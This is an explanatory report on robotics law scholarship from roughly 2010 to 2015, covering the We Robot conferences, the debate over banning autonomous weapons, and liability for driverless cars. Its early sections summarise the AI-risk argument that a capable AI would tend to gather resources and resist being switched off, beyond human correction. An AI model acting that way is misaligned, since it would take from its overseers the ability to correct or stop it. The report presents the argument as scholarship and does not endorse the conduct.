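# Robotics law before 2015 and why it left out general AI

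## What was robotics law before 2015, and what was meant by general AI?

Robotics law is the area of legal scholarship that treats robots as a distinct subject. It took shape in North America between about 2010 and 2015, as drones and driverless cars left the laboratory and legislators began to write rules for them. Its founding scholars asked who should pay when these machines injure someone and how drones affect privacy. They wrote hardly anything about the risk that an artificial intelligence (AI) as capable as a human, or much more capable, might escape human control and cause a catastrophe. In those years, the people who worried about that risk were mostly philosophers and computer scientists.

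The lawyers met at We Robot, an annual conference that A. Michael Froomkin, a law professor at the University of Miami, founded in 2012 (University of Miami School of Law, *We Robot*). Ryan Calo, who would soon teach law at the University of Washington, sat on the first programme committee and posted the call for papers in November 2011 (*We Robot*, 2011). Neil Richards, a law professor, and William Smart, a computer scientist, gave the opening paper (University of Miami School of Law, *We Robot 2012*, 2012). Ian Kerr of the University of Ottawa later edited *Robot Law* with Calo and Froomkin. Jack Balkin, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, wrote a long reply to Calo.

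Many of them came from cyberlaw, the legal study of the internet, which began in the mid-1990s. Kerr had written about software that coaxes information out of shoppers, and Balkin about free speech online. Cyberlawyers were used to cases where a new property of the internet left an old doctrine without clear answers. For example, because a website can be opened at any distance, it was unclear whether a California company could be sued in Pennsylvania just because people there could open its site. In the *Zippo* case, a federal court said such a suit was allowed if the site was interactive and did more than display information, but some later courts applied a different standard.

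Calo saw robots as the next technology of this kind. In *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015) he named three properties that he expected to trouble the courts. "Embodiment" is a robot's physical presence, which means that software can injure people as well as lose data. "Emergence" is useful behaviour that the people who built or run the machine could not predict in detail. "Social valence" is people's tendency to react to robots as though they were alive. This tendency is so strong that soldiers have put themselves in danger to save a military robot. All three properties describe machines that already existed or that companies were about to sell.

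### What counted as a robot

Calo's definition came from engineering, where it is called the sense-think-act paradigm. A robot takes in information about the world, processes it, and acts on the world. A laptop with a camera is not a robot under this definition because it can sense and process its surroundings but does not act on them. A remote-controlled car with a camera senses and acts, but it is not a robot either because the person holding the controls does the thinking.

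Each of the three abilities comes in degrees. NASA's rover on Mars works largely under human direction, yet its software can override a command that would send it over a cliff. By then, driverless cars had covered hundreds of thousands of miles with nobody steering. "Acting" is the hardest ability to define. Calo counted a system as acting only if it changes its environment directly, and showing information on a screen is not enough. But he also imagined a program that controls a projected human figure walking about a room, has sensors, speakers and a line of credit, and can order takeaway food. He thought it would be rather arbitrary to deny that this program acts on the world.

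Froomkin gave a livelier version in the publicity for the first conference, which appears in Hizook's *Robotics and Law New We Robot Conference*: "Think of a robot as an iPhone with a corkscrew and a chainsaw attached." Richards and Smart defined a robot as a built system that displays both physical and mental agency but is not biologically alive, according to a review of their paper in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship. In *How Should the Law Think About Robots?* (2016), they also warned lawyers never to reason as if robots were "just like people", a mistake they named the Android Fallacy.

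In *The Path of Robotics Law* (2015), Balkin declined to distinguish sharply between robots and AI programs that have no body, because he expected the two to merge and because a program that destabilises a stock market can do catastrophic harm without touching anyone.

These definitions of a robot may have turned lawyers' attention away from general AI, but they did not rule it out. A superhuman program in a data centre that only answered typed questions would fail Calo's test. If it could also spend money and direct machinery, it would look much like his projected figure with the line of credit, only more capable. Balkin's definition included software from the start.

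### General AI and superintelligence

Nearly all AI before 2015 was "narrow", meaning that it did one kind of thing, such as playing chess or recommending films. A general AI can do most of the intellectual tasks that humans can do. Writers also called it artificial general intelligence (AGI) or human-level AI, though the terms differ slightly. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) describes AGI as performing at or above the human level across a wide variety of domains, including ones new to it. The paper also notes that "AGI", unlike "human-level AI", does not presume that the machine's intelligence would resemble a human's.

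For a survey of working scientists in 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom coined the term "high-level machine intelligence" because they found the existing terms too loaded. They defined it as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They also asked which lines of research might contribute most to building one, and respondents could choose as many as they liked. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016) reports that 48 per cent chose cognitive science, the most popular option, and 4 per cent chose robotics. Only 170 of the 549 people invited replied, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but a gap that wide suggests that experts on general AI did not think of it as a branch of robotics. Some of them did think that a body would help, since 35 per cent chose "embodied systems", a separate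 option.

Superintelligence is a step beyond general AI. Bostrom defined it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every domain of interest. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers suggested that such a machine should be at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. The usual argument that general AI would lead to superintelligence goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who made it in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine better than humans at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. Its successor would be better still, and so on, in what Good called an intelligence explosion.

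### The people who worried about it

In this report, "the AI risk community" means the researchers who studied catastrophe from general AI, few of whom were lawyers. The blog post *AI Researchers On AI Risk* reproduces a passage in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell listed the organisations working on the question: the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where Bostrom worked, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, and the Future of Life Institute at Harvard and MIT. In 2010 the subject was still barely respectable. Chalmers observed that most of the discussion had taken place outside universities, on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops, and he guessed that its speculative flavour had put academics off.

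Sotala and Yampolskiy set out the community's central argument. Businesses and armies save money by handing tasks to machines, so general AIs would make a growing share of decisions, and people would find it increasingly hard to take those decisions back. The change might also come abruptly, for instance if an AI became good enough at programming to improve its own software. Gaining resources and staying switched on would help such a machine reach almost any goal, so a machine acting efficiently would tend to pursue both. Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro had pressed this last point.

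Writing good values into a machine is hard because nobody has stated human values precisely. A machine told to satisfy as many preferences as possible might alter people's brains so that they want only what is easy to supply.

Russell thought that critics still needed to answer this case. In late 2014, according to CSER's *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014), he wrote that they had refuted many weak arguments for AI risk but had left those of Omohundro and Bostrom largely unchallenged. He proposed a technical remedy, which was for researchers to aim to build systems that are provably aligned with human values. Sotala and Yampolskiy, however, included regulation among the more promising responses for the medium term, and lawyers could have contributed to at least that topic.

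### Consciousness, ability and loss of control

Much writing about advanced machines, by lawyers and others, fails to distinguish between consciousness, ability and loss of control. Consciousness means having experiences, and it matters chiefly to whether a machine could have rights. Ability means what the machine can do. Loss of control means that people could no longer correct or stop the machine if it did something they never intended.

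A machine might be highly capable without being conscious. Chalmers allowed for this by measuring intelligence purely through behaviour, so that a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it felt anything. People could also lose control of a machine that was not conscious and hated no one. On Sotala and Yampolskiy's account, indifference to human survival would be enough. Journalists got this wrong often enough that Dafoe and Russell were still correcting them in 2016, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*.

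People can lose control of a machine on a small scale even if it lacks human-level ability. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading helped wipe out a significant part of the American stock market's value within minutes, before any human supervisor could step in. A conscious machine, on the other hand, could be harmless. The legal scholar James Boyle imagined an AI that announces it is self-aware, and asked whether its owners may switch it off. This question about rights would be just as hard to answer if the machine posed no danger to anybody.

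Calo's caveat about such machines shows how easily the three are confused. He begins with robots that achieve "a human-like consciousness", then doubts that AI will "approximate human intelligence" in the foreseeable future, and ends with robots that "wake up". His doubt about intelligence is relevant to loss of control, because a less capable machine is easier to stop, but doubt that machines will become conscious is no evidence about whether a very capable one would be safe.

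### The order of events

- 2011: Nevada passed the first law on driverless cars. Calo (2014), in *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission*, counts it among the first robot-specific laws in recent memory.
- 2012: Congress passed the FAA Modernization and Reform Act, which told the Federal Aviation Administration to plan for civilian drones in the national airspace by 2015.
- 21–22 April 2012: the first We Robot conference met in Coral Gables, Florida, with panels on robots in homes, in hospitals and on battlefields, as the University of Miami's *We Robot 2012 Conference arrives at Miami Law* (2012) describes.
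- 2014: Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, the book that carried the argument about loss of control to a wide public. In September of the same year Calo proposed a federal robotics commission, a body that would at first advise other agencies and make no rules.
- 2015: the *California Law Review* published Calo's article on cyberlaw, and its online companion published Balkin's reply.

The last entry is too late for a period that ends before 2015, but Calo's article still belongs in that period because he announced the draft in March 2014, in a post called *Robotics and the New Cyberlaw*. A month later, speakers and audience at We Robot debated the question "Is robotics the new Cyberlaw?", among others, according to the University of Miami's *We Robot 2014 Conference Focuses on Legal and Policy Issues* (2014). Calo kept revising, and some footnotes in the printed version cite web pages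 he visited in March 2015, so individual sentences may have been written later than the argument around them.

The case for including Balkin's essay, *The Path of Robotics Law* (2015), is weaker because he announced it on his blog only in March of that year. This report includes it because it answers Calo's 2014 argument and sets out a senior cyberlawyer's view of what the field was about. The other works also took time to be published. Richards and Smart presented their paper in 2012, but it came out in a book in 2016, and the full report of Müller and Bostrom's survey took about three years to appear.

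### Which silence

"Silence" here describes only the scholars who wrote about robotics law for We Robot and the American law reviews between about 2010 and 2015, not lawyers in general. They left out the danger that a general or superintelligent AI would act against human interests and that nobody would be able to stop it.

Legal writers did discuss human-level machines, but mostly to ask whether one could be a legal person. They discussed unpredictable software constantly, since emergence is one of Calo's three properties, but the harms they considered were car crashes, libel and falls in the stock market. An article from those years on how the law might keep a superhuman AI under human control would count against the claim of silence, but one on whether a conscious machine may vote would not.

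## What did the We Robot conferences discuss?

We Robot began as an attempt to get lawyers and robot builders talking before robots were common. The University of Miami reported after the first meeting that Froomkin wanted a conversation between "people who make the robots and those who make the rules". The call for papers that Calo posted in November 2011 therefore invited builders as well as scholars. Builders did not need a legal argument and could show a machine or describe the legal trouble it had caused.

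The organisers suggested mostly practical topics to scholars. These included robots working beside people in small businesses and hospitals, licences for robots on the roads, privacy, the use of robots by police and armies, software that might be practising law or medicine without a licence, and liability when a robotic limb acts on its wearer's unconscious command. Two other topics, responsibility for robots that show emergent behaviour and the differences between virtual and physical robots, came a little closer to general AI, but neither mentioned machines as capable as people. The organisers called the list "only examples" and invited papers on other subjects, so scholars could have submitted a synopsis about superhuman machines by the deadline of 12 January 2012.

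Accounts differ slightly on who started the conference. University of Miami School of Law (2013) credits Froomkin. The journalist Wendy Grossman, who has attended nearly every meeting, names Calo and Kerr as co-founders in netwars' *A short history of We Robot, 2026 edition* (2026). Froomkin, Calo and Kerr all sat on the programme committee for the second meeting, along with Smart, Dan Siciliano of Stanford Law School and Leila Takayama of the robot maker Willow Garage.

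The format was unusual because a discussant presented each paper instead of its author. The discussant had at most ten minutes and spent most of them on criticism. The author then had five minutes to reply, and the rest of the session was a general discussion that only made sense to people who had read the paper beforehand. Most sessions in 2012 followed this order, according to the University of Miami School of Law's *Video Archive of We Robot 2012* (2012).

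Discussants often came from another discipline. In 2014 a specialist in human-computer interaction from Carnegie Mellon discussed a law professor's paper on housework, and a Microsoft employee discussed one on the law of automation. Engineers could also give the lawyers a more realistic view of robots. Grossman took the title of her report on the first meeting, "A really fancy hammer with a gun", from Smart.

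According to Lawfare's *WeRobot2014 Conference Underway at University of Miami* (2014), We Robot had become the key conference on the law, policy and ethics of robots by April 2014. Its programmes are therefore the closest thing there is to a full survey of the field.

### The papers of 2012, 2013 and 2014

The 2012 programme from the University of Miami School of Law lists 15 presentations. Twelve were papers, and the other three were project talks about the work of the company Liquid Robotics, a set of very small aircraft, and an online community for robot ethics. University of Miami School of Law's *We Robot 2014 Program* (2014) lists 15 papers, two demonstrations, and an audience quiz in which Smart asked people what they thought a robot was. For 2013, when Calo chaired the conference at Stanford, the count comes from recordings listed on the website Robohub, so it would miss any paper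 whose session wasn't recorded. The recordings include nine titled papers, a panel on intellectual property, an industry roundtable, and a robot demonstration.

The table lists each of these 36 papers under one subject, based on its title. If the title names one setting, such as war, policing or civilian drones, that setting is the subject. If the title names no setting, or more than one, the paper is listed under its panel's setting, if the panel had one. The remaining papers are listed by the legal or ethical question in their titles. The table omits project talks, demonstrations and panels without papers.

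| Subject | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily life, work, privacy and the ethics of design | 2 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| Liability, licensing and commercial risk | 2 | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| Armed robots and war | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Policing, surveillance and courts | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Civilian drones | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| General theory of robots and law | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| All papers | 12 | 9 | 15 | 36 |

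The largest group of papers covers a mix of topics. Kate Darling of MIT wrote about legal protection for social robots, Sinziana Gutiu about sex robots and consent, and Ann Bartow about the possibility that household robots would add to housework. Half the policing papers came from a single team, mostly from the US Military Academy at West Point, who returned every year with the law professor Woodrow Hartzog to discuss machines that enforce the law. Their 2013 paper, described in Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), dealt with writing law into computer systems.

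The mix of subjects changed from year to year. Papers on war fell from four to none, while papers on civilian drones rose from none to four as the Federal Aviation Administration worked towards its 2015 deadline. Liability and commercial risk took up more of the 2013 programme because the programme committee, chaired by Calo, had announced that the meeting was "focused on the immediate commercial prospects of robotics". Its sponsors included Microsoft, the law firm Ropes & Gray and AUVSI, a trade association for makers of unmanned vehicles. Superintelligence would have been out of place at that meeting, so its absence in 2013 is weak evidence about the field. Its absence in 2012 is stronger evidence, because the call for papers that year was open to any subject.

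No title in any of the three years mentions superintelligence, human-level machines or a machine that its owners cannot stop. No way of sorting the papers would produce a group on losing control of general AI, though another person might well classify some of them differently. One of the drone papers, for example, is about product liability and insurance, and Judge Curtis Karnow's paper on tort law and machine learning could count as general theory.

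The titles are good evidence of what the authors chose to present as their subject, but weaker evidence of what they wrote. Only one of the 36 titles names driverless cars, though robotics lawyers often wrote about them. Papers could also have discussed general AI without naming it in their titles, and a few titles give reason to check: J. Storrs Hall's on "machine agency", Jason Millar and Kerr's on "expert robots", and Kerr and Carissima Mathen's *Chief Justice John Roberts is a Robot*.

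The programmes also list only what the organisers accepted, so superintelligence may be missing because the committee rejected a paper on it, rather than because nobody submitted one. Nobody kept a record of the informal sessions that the 2014 programme scheduled at local restaurants.

### The argument over banning autonomous weapons

A sixth of the papers are about armed robots, but these were the only robots that the field seriously debated banning. Some people wanted governments to stop anyone from ever building them. For cars, drones and household robots, lawyers mostly asked on what terms society should allow them.

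The 2012 conference closed with a panel of four papers on the subject. Oren Gross asked who bears criminal responsibility when an autonomous robot commits an international crime. Kerr and Katie Szilagyi argued that such robots would multiply the effect of military necessity, the principle that allows an army the force it needs to win. Markus Wagner wrote about the "dehumanization" of the laws of war, and Richard O'Meara, a retired brigadier general, offered "some cautions", a phrase from his paper's title.

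The public campaign took off seven months later, in November 2012, when Human Rights Watch (2012) published *Losing Humanity*. The 50-page report called on governments to ban fully autonomous weapons before anyone had them. It defined these as weapons that could choose and fire on targets without human intervention. Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch recalled in Ethik und Militär's *The Need for a Preemptive Prohibition on Fully Autonomous Weapons* that until then only a small community of soldiers, scientists, ethicists and lawyers had known much about the subject.

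The best-known case against a ban predates that report. It is *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers* (2012), by Kenneth Anderson of American University and Matthew Waxman of Columbia, who dated their draft 5 April, just before the first We Robot. They were answering earlier campaigners, including the British group Article 36, which had compared autonomous weapons to landmines.

Both sides started from the same two rules of war. The rule of distinction requires that a weapon can be aimed at military targets and not at civilians. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain. Some roboticists were trying to turn these rules into software. A robot might begin with a fixed list of lawful targets, such as anyone shooting at it, and learn from there. For proportionality, it would estimate the harm and the gain, subtract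 the harm from the gain, and hold its fire if the result was too low. Anderson and Waxman called this comparison "apples and oranges" and found the task daunting, because no accepted formula exists even for human commanders.

Campaigners doubted that any machine would ever manage it. Human Rights Watch argued that the weapons would lack the human qualities that help to restrain the killing of civilians. Anderson and Waxman accepted that this might be true, even in the far future. But they thought a prediction about decades of engineering was a poor basis for a ban, because soldiers also kill civilians out of fear or revenge, and a machine might do better. Their *Armed Robots*, in The New Republic, went further, saying it would be morally wrong not to seek such gains. Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* replied that, without a ban, states might deploy the weapons before the software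 was good enough and set off an arms race.

Nobody could settle the engineering question in 2012, so Anderson and Waxman disagreed with Human Rights Watch about what to do in the meantime. Human Rights Watch wanted to rule out a harm that might come before any benefit, while Anderson and Waxman wanted to leave room for the benefit even though it might never come.

The campaigners had the stronger argument on accountability. Human Rights Watch argued that if nobody could be held responsible for a machine's killings, the law would lose some of its power to deter. Anderson and Waxman answered that criminal trials are only one way of enforcing the laws of war, and that insisting on them could block machines that would save lives. They conceded a good deal in that answer, and more in a footnote. There they doubted that responsibility could rest with the last person to give an order, as the British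 defence ministry had said it would, because the machines would be too fast and too opaque. They thought courts would either excuse almost anyone who had relied on the machine's design, or hold people strictly liable under a rule that might never be applied.

They also doubted that a person at the controls is much of a safeguard. The American ship-defence system Aegis once identified an Iranian airliner as an enemy aircraft, and its human operators trusted the identification and shot the airliner down.

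Some critics held that letting a machine decide to kill is wrong, however well it does so. Anderson and Waxman said little in reply, since a person either accepts that principle or does not. They responded more fully to the worry that governments would go to war more readily if their own soldiers were safe. Giving up a more precise weapon for that reason, they argued, meant using soldiers and civilians as hostages to deter politicians from war. They added that the same objection would apply to remotely piloted drones and any other technology that makes fighting safer.

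Their main argument was that states would never agree on which weapon to forbid, because robots would become autonomous gradually. They imagined a small armed robot that scouts ahead of peacekeepers in a city. At first it looks for enemy weapons and alerts a soldier, who decides whether to shoot. In the next version, the robot starts the attack and the soldier can only veto it. Then the enemy learns to jam the radio link, so the engineers cut the link and let the robot run on its own programming. Each step solves an ordinary military problem, and no one decides at any point to build a killer robot.

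Anderson and Waxman also doubted that American restraint would keep the technology from spreading, since cars and care robots would need similar software. They cited the We Robot programme as evidence of how far robots were entering ordinary life.

The argument from gradual change is strong, but it proves less than its proponents claimed. Laws often draw lines on gradual scales, as speed limits do. Gradual change does make agreement harder, especially among states that already own something close to the line. In November 2012 the Pentagon produced a workable definition of an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The following spring, Anderson and Waxman pointed out in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* that some missile defences already fitted this definition, including the American Patriot and Israel's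 Iron Dome. A ban based on it would therefore have covered systems that their owners had no intention of giving up.

The two sides met at We Robot in April 2013, on a panel that Calo moderated. Anderson and Waxman sat beside Peter Asaro of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, whose paper was about banning the weapons on human rights grounds. That spring a coalition of campaign groups launched a worldwide effort to ban "killer robots", and Anderson and Waxman criticised the effort in Lawfare's *Autonomous Weapons Systems*. The argument went on for years, and Human Rights Watch (2016) published another report, which rebutted 16 objections to a ban.

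Although Anderson and Waxman opposed a ban, they wanted the United States to review its own weapons strictly, say openly what standards it applied, and persuade other countries to adopt them. They called the suggestion that lawyers should wait until the weapons existed "short-sighted and mistaken", because designs are hard to change once they have settled. They thought these weapons might be decades away, so at least some people at We Robot were willing to argue about a distant and uncertain technology. General AI's distance therefore cannot be the whole reason it was missing from the programme.

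### Why a ban on weapons was thinkable

A body of law already existed for weapons. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires its members to check whether a new weapon would be lawful while they are still developing it. The United States never joined that treaty but carries out such reviews anyway. States also had a forum in the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, to which they can add a protocol for each kind of weapon they want to restrict.

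States had already used the Convention to ban blinding lasers pre-emptively, as Common Dreams (2015) noted when a new Human Rights Watch report appeared. That ban came into force in 1998, after a campaign led by Human Rights Watch and the Red Cross. Anderson and Waxman attributed much of its success to military officers, who disliked the weapon themselves.

A treaty also needs something definite to forbid. Anderson and Waxman argued that the ban on chemical weapons works fairly well because everyone knows what the finished weapon is, and the hard part is policing ingredients that industry also uses. They thought autonomous weapons were too poorly defined for a similar ban, and general AI would have been even harder to define. Nobody could describe the finished product in terms an inspector could use, so a treaty would have had to draw a line somewhere in the steady improvement of ordinary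 software. Most of the research was also civilian, and no law required a government to review such a system before somebody switched it on.

The campaign's central demand was "meaningful human control", which meant that a person should decide on each attack. A sentry gun that fires without a person's approval breaks that rule, even if its owner can switch it off at any moment. The demand didn't address the AI risk community's worry, which was about machines that nobody would be able to switch off.

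The Convention's members decide by consensus, which also gave opponents of a ban an easy way to stop one. In Geneva on 21 November 2026, the members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Russia had refused to accept the word "negotiate", Løvold reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026).

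## How did legal scholars treat driverless cars, drones and harm done by learning machines?

Lawyers expected driverless cars to save lives. David Vladeck, in *Machines Without Principals* (2014), cited more than 5.3 million crashes in the United States in 2011, with about 32,000 deaths, and an estimate that driver error plays a part in 95 per cent of crashes. Software does not get drunk or fall asleep, but even a very safe car would sometimes hit somebody. The driver usually pays for the harm, so much of the legal writing on driverless cars was about who should pay when there is no driver.

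In the United States, injured people mostly seek compensation through tort law, the law of civil wrongs, which judges in each state have built up case by case. Patrick Hubbard, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, gave the fullest account of how it would apply to robots, and his draft was on the programme of the first We Robot. In *Sophisticated Robots*, Hubbard (2014) treated safety as one value among several. Factories kept people safe from robots by fencing them off or making them stop whenever someone came near, and he asked whether society was giving up too many benefits for that much protection. People had accepted cars despite the deaths, pollution and urban sprawl, and he thought they might come to accept robots in the same way.

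### Negligence and foreseeable harm

Most personal injury claims rest on negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. Hubbard's test for negligence compares the cost of foreseeable accidents (AC), with each injury multiplied by its probability, with the cost of a feasible precaution that would prevent them (SC). A person is negligent if AC > SC and they go ahead without the precaution.

Suppose a company sells 100,000 cars and could fit each with a better sensor for $50. SC is then $5 million. If the sensor would prevent 20 injuries costing an average of $400,000, AC is $8 million, and the company is negligent if it leaves the sensor out.

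Both figures depend on what people could reasonably have known at the time. Foreseeable misuse also counts. Car makers, for example, know that some people will drive drunk, so they must fit doors that stay shut in a collision.

Learning software makes it harder to say what a company could have foreseen. Peter Asaro pointed out in *The Liability Problem for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2016) that a system which keeps learning after its sale responds to data its designers never saw. Even a careful maker may therefore be unable to predict what it will do. Calo listed foreseeability among the doctrines that robots might force courts to revise.

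Courts usually require a defendant to have foreseen only the kind of harm, not the exact chain of events, which narrows the problem. If a driverless car picks up a strange habit at junctions and hits a cyclist, its maker can hardly argue that this kind of harm was unforeseeable. Liability is harder to establish when the kind of harm is new. If a cleaning robot learns that floors stay cleaner when the front door is locked, and locks a child outside on a freezing night, a court might well decide that a reasonable maker of vacuum cleaners would not have foreseen the risk of frostbite.

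### Proving that a product was defective

Someone injured by a defective product can sue every company that sold it, from the manufacturer to the dealer. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from the maker's own plans, such as when a part has three bolts instead of the four in the blueprint. The maker is liable for such a defect however careful its quality control was. A design defect is harder to prove, because the victim must usually show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk and cost less than the harm it prevented. A missing or inadequate warning can also make a product defective.

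Vladeck, a law professor at Georgetown, used a 1957 Louisiana case to show how the design test would work. The claimant, a Mrs Arnold, had hurried into Canal Street in New Orleans without looking, in front of a car driven by a Mr Reuther. The court refused to blame him because a human being "is not a mechanical robot" and needs a moment to react.

Vladeck imagined a driverless car in Reuther's place. If cars of this type can normally avoid anyone they detect 12 feet away, and this one could detect Mrs Arnold at 15 feet but hit her anyway, she would probably win, because the rest of the industry has already shown that better performance is affordable. If a normal car needs 15 feet and the sensors detect her at 12, almost any driverless car would have hit her. To win, she would need an engineer to testify that a better car was possible, and probably an economist to testify that it was worth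 the cost, while the manufacturer would bring its own experts.

In some states jurors may ask instead how safe an ordinary consumer would expect the product to be. Publicity about the end of road accidents might help Mrs Arnold in those states, but judges often doubt that consumers have useful expectations about such complicated machines.

These cases are expensive. The victim's lawyer generally pays for the experts and gets the money back only by winning, so lawyers rarely take cases over minor injuries. Hubbard found that workers hurt by industrial robots had mostly lost their suits against manufacturers.

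He thought proof might be almost impossible because the coming cars would learn and would exchange information with other cars and with the road. After a collision between two of them, an expert might be unable to tell what had gone wrong or in which system. Balkin added in *The Path of Robotics Law* that many different people may have written the code, which spreads responsibility even further.

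Even an ordinary programming error is awkward to classify. The maker pays automatically if lawyers call it a manufacturing defect, but if they call it a design defect, the victim has to show that the maker could reasonably have avoided it. Hubbard preferred to call it a design defect, because a flow chart is less exact than a blueprint and the same code runs in every car of the model. His choice favours manufacturers because it makes the victim's case harder to prove. A programmer can often fix a bug quickly once a crash has revealed it, but in a car with 100 million lines of code, this is poor evidence that a reasonable programmer would have caught it before the sale.

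Victims do not always have to identify the defect that caused their injury. Toyota received more than 60,000 complaints that its cars had accelerated on their own. Engineers never found a specific defect, but in 2013 an Oklahoma jury awarded $3 million over one crash, apparently because it thought the car was more likely than the driver to have caused it. Courts allow this inference when the failure is of a kind that a defect normally causes. The inference is strongest when many similar failures have occurred, so it would be less helpful to someone harmed by a driverless car that behaved strangely only once.

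### Could a robot be somebody's agent?

Employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work. Asaro gave the example of a delivery driver who hits a parked car. The victim can sue the company if the driver was on the usual round, but can sue only the driver if the driver had taken the truck to visit a friend, which lawyers call a "frolic".

The philosopher Samir Chopra, who presented Hubbard's draft in 2012, raised the possibility of applying the same rule to robots, according to notes by the law professor Josh Blackman. Chopra blogged that day from the University of Miami School of Law, where the audience had argued about whether robots were more like animals or children. He had asked Hubbard how a court should recognise emergent behaviour, and how it should define autonomy, since some humans would not meet Kant's definition.

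Vladeck thought that the law of agency worked well for existing robots, because people still determined what the machines did. A fully autonomous car might depart from its instructions, as the computer HAL does in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. It would then no longer be acting on anyone's behalf, like an employee who drives off on personal business (a "frolic" in legal terms). The victim could sue the employee but could not sue the car, because it is not a person.

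The law has other ways of filling this gap. The keeper of an escaped tiger is liable for any harm it does, and nobody has to decide whether the tiger was the keeper's agent. Judges or legislators could make a robot's owner or manufacturer liable on the same basis. They would have to decide which robots to treat like tigers and which like dogs, whose owners face a milder rule. Asaro doubted that a robot that kept learning would reliably stay in its category.

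### Why physical injury made a difference

Before robots, software companies had paid for few of the losses their products caused. Under the economic loss doctrine, a buyer whose product fails without hurting anyone or damaging anything else cannot sue in tort and must rely on the contract. Software contracts often disclaim nearly all liability. In 1994 a federal appeals court rejected a tort claim against IBM over a failed disk drive, and the buyer had no contract claim either, because the seller had disclaimed all remedies.

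Calo remarked that hardly anyone would think of suing Microsoft because Word froze and destroyed a manuscript. In his account, the courts wanted to avoid dividing the blame among the many people who write, sell and use the programs on a single computer.

The doctrine does not cover injuries to people or damage to their other property. A user who loses work when a bug freezes a word processor can do little about it, but a user hit in the face by a robot's arm because of a similar bug can sue in tort. The robot's maker cannot easily use a contract to avoid liability either. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on sales that almost every state has adopted, courts presume that a clause limiting liability for injuries from consumer goods is too unfair to enforce.

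A software error that was only an annoyance on a computer could lead to a lawsuit once the software controlled a physical machine, even if the code was no worse than before. This also gave lawyers a reason to concentrate on machines that can hit people. If a program destroyed people's savings through bad trades, the economic loss doctrine would bar most tort claims, however large the losses.

### Should manufacturers pay less or more?

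Calo (2011) feared that liability would lead companies to sell closed robots with one or two functions instead of robots that anyone can program. In *Open Robotics*, he compared household robots with the personal computers of 30 years earlier, which had flourished partly because outsiders could write programs for them, including programs that the manufacturers had never imagined. A robot that accepted outside software might flourish in the same way, but its maker could face lawsuits over other people's code.

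He proposed a limited immunity. The maker of an open robot would not be liable for harm caused by what users did with it, but would remain liable for its own faults. Congress had already given comparable protection to websites for what their users post, and to gun makers for what buyers do with guns. A victim might get nothing under this plan, because the author of a faulty program could be a teenager with no money. The plan would be fairer if owners also had to carry insurance.

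Gary Marchant and Rachel Lindor raised a related concern about cars in *The Coming Collision Between Autonomous Vehicles and the Liability System* (2012). Drivers and their insurers pay for most accidents today, but if the car drives itself, victims will sue the manufacturer. Even if driverless cars cut deaths on American roads from 32,000 a year to 3,200, manufacturers might have to defend claims over most of the remaining deaths, and some could decide that selling the safer car was not worth it. Marchant and Lindor discussed ways to protect manufacturers, including legislation.

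Their argument is weaker if manufacturers can raise their prices. Drivers already pay for accidents through insurance premiums, and buyers who no longer needed an expensive policy could pay more for the car. Liability would then hold back safer cars mainly if juries were harsher on companies than on drivers, or if awards were unpredictable. Economists have since tried to find the best liability rules. Guerra and Pi (2024), in *Tort Law for Robots*, modelled which rules would encourage consumers to adopt safer machines while giving manufacturers a reason to do research. *Liability for Robots I* proposes mixing negligence with strict liability for manufacturers.

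Hubbard thought existing law struck a fair balance, and he criticised proposals for immunity and for no-fault insurance. He noted that car makers had kept adding software despite lawsuits over cruise control, and that the maker of the da Vinci surgical robot was still successful after facing about 50 product liability suits. But these examples are products that reached the market, so they don't show what other companies decided not to build. Hubbard also accepted that victims who could not explain an accident would lose, as such victims had for centuries.

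Vladeck wanted to help those victims. He imagined Mrs Arnold stepping out again, this time in front of a car programmed to avoid hitting people above all else. The car could swerve into a brick wall, which its passengers would probably survive, or brake hard and risk a collision from behind. Instead it slowed gently and hit her. Every part worked, and nobody intended the car to respond this way. Jurors might even find its choice sensible, since it protected the passengers. Under existing law, Mrs Arnold would have great trouble winning a lawsuit.

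Vladeck proposed strict liability for such cases, so that the companies behind the car would pay whether or not anyone could show a fault. He thought it unfair to leave blameless victims with the cost when the companies could spread it through their prices. A passenger or bystander would fit this argument better than Mrs Arnold, who stepped into the road without looking. He added that strict liability would save a great deal in legal fees and make companies' costs more predictable, and so easier to plan for.

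If only the manufacturer paid, the suppliers of sensors and software would have less reason to improve them. Vladeck therefore suggested adapting a doctrine that consumer regulators use against related firms engaged in fraud, to make all the companies that built the car jointly liable. Another option was to make the car a legal person with its own insurance policy and a switch that would disable the car if the policy lapsed. This kind of legal personhood is an accounting device, so a car, like a company, could have it without being conscious.

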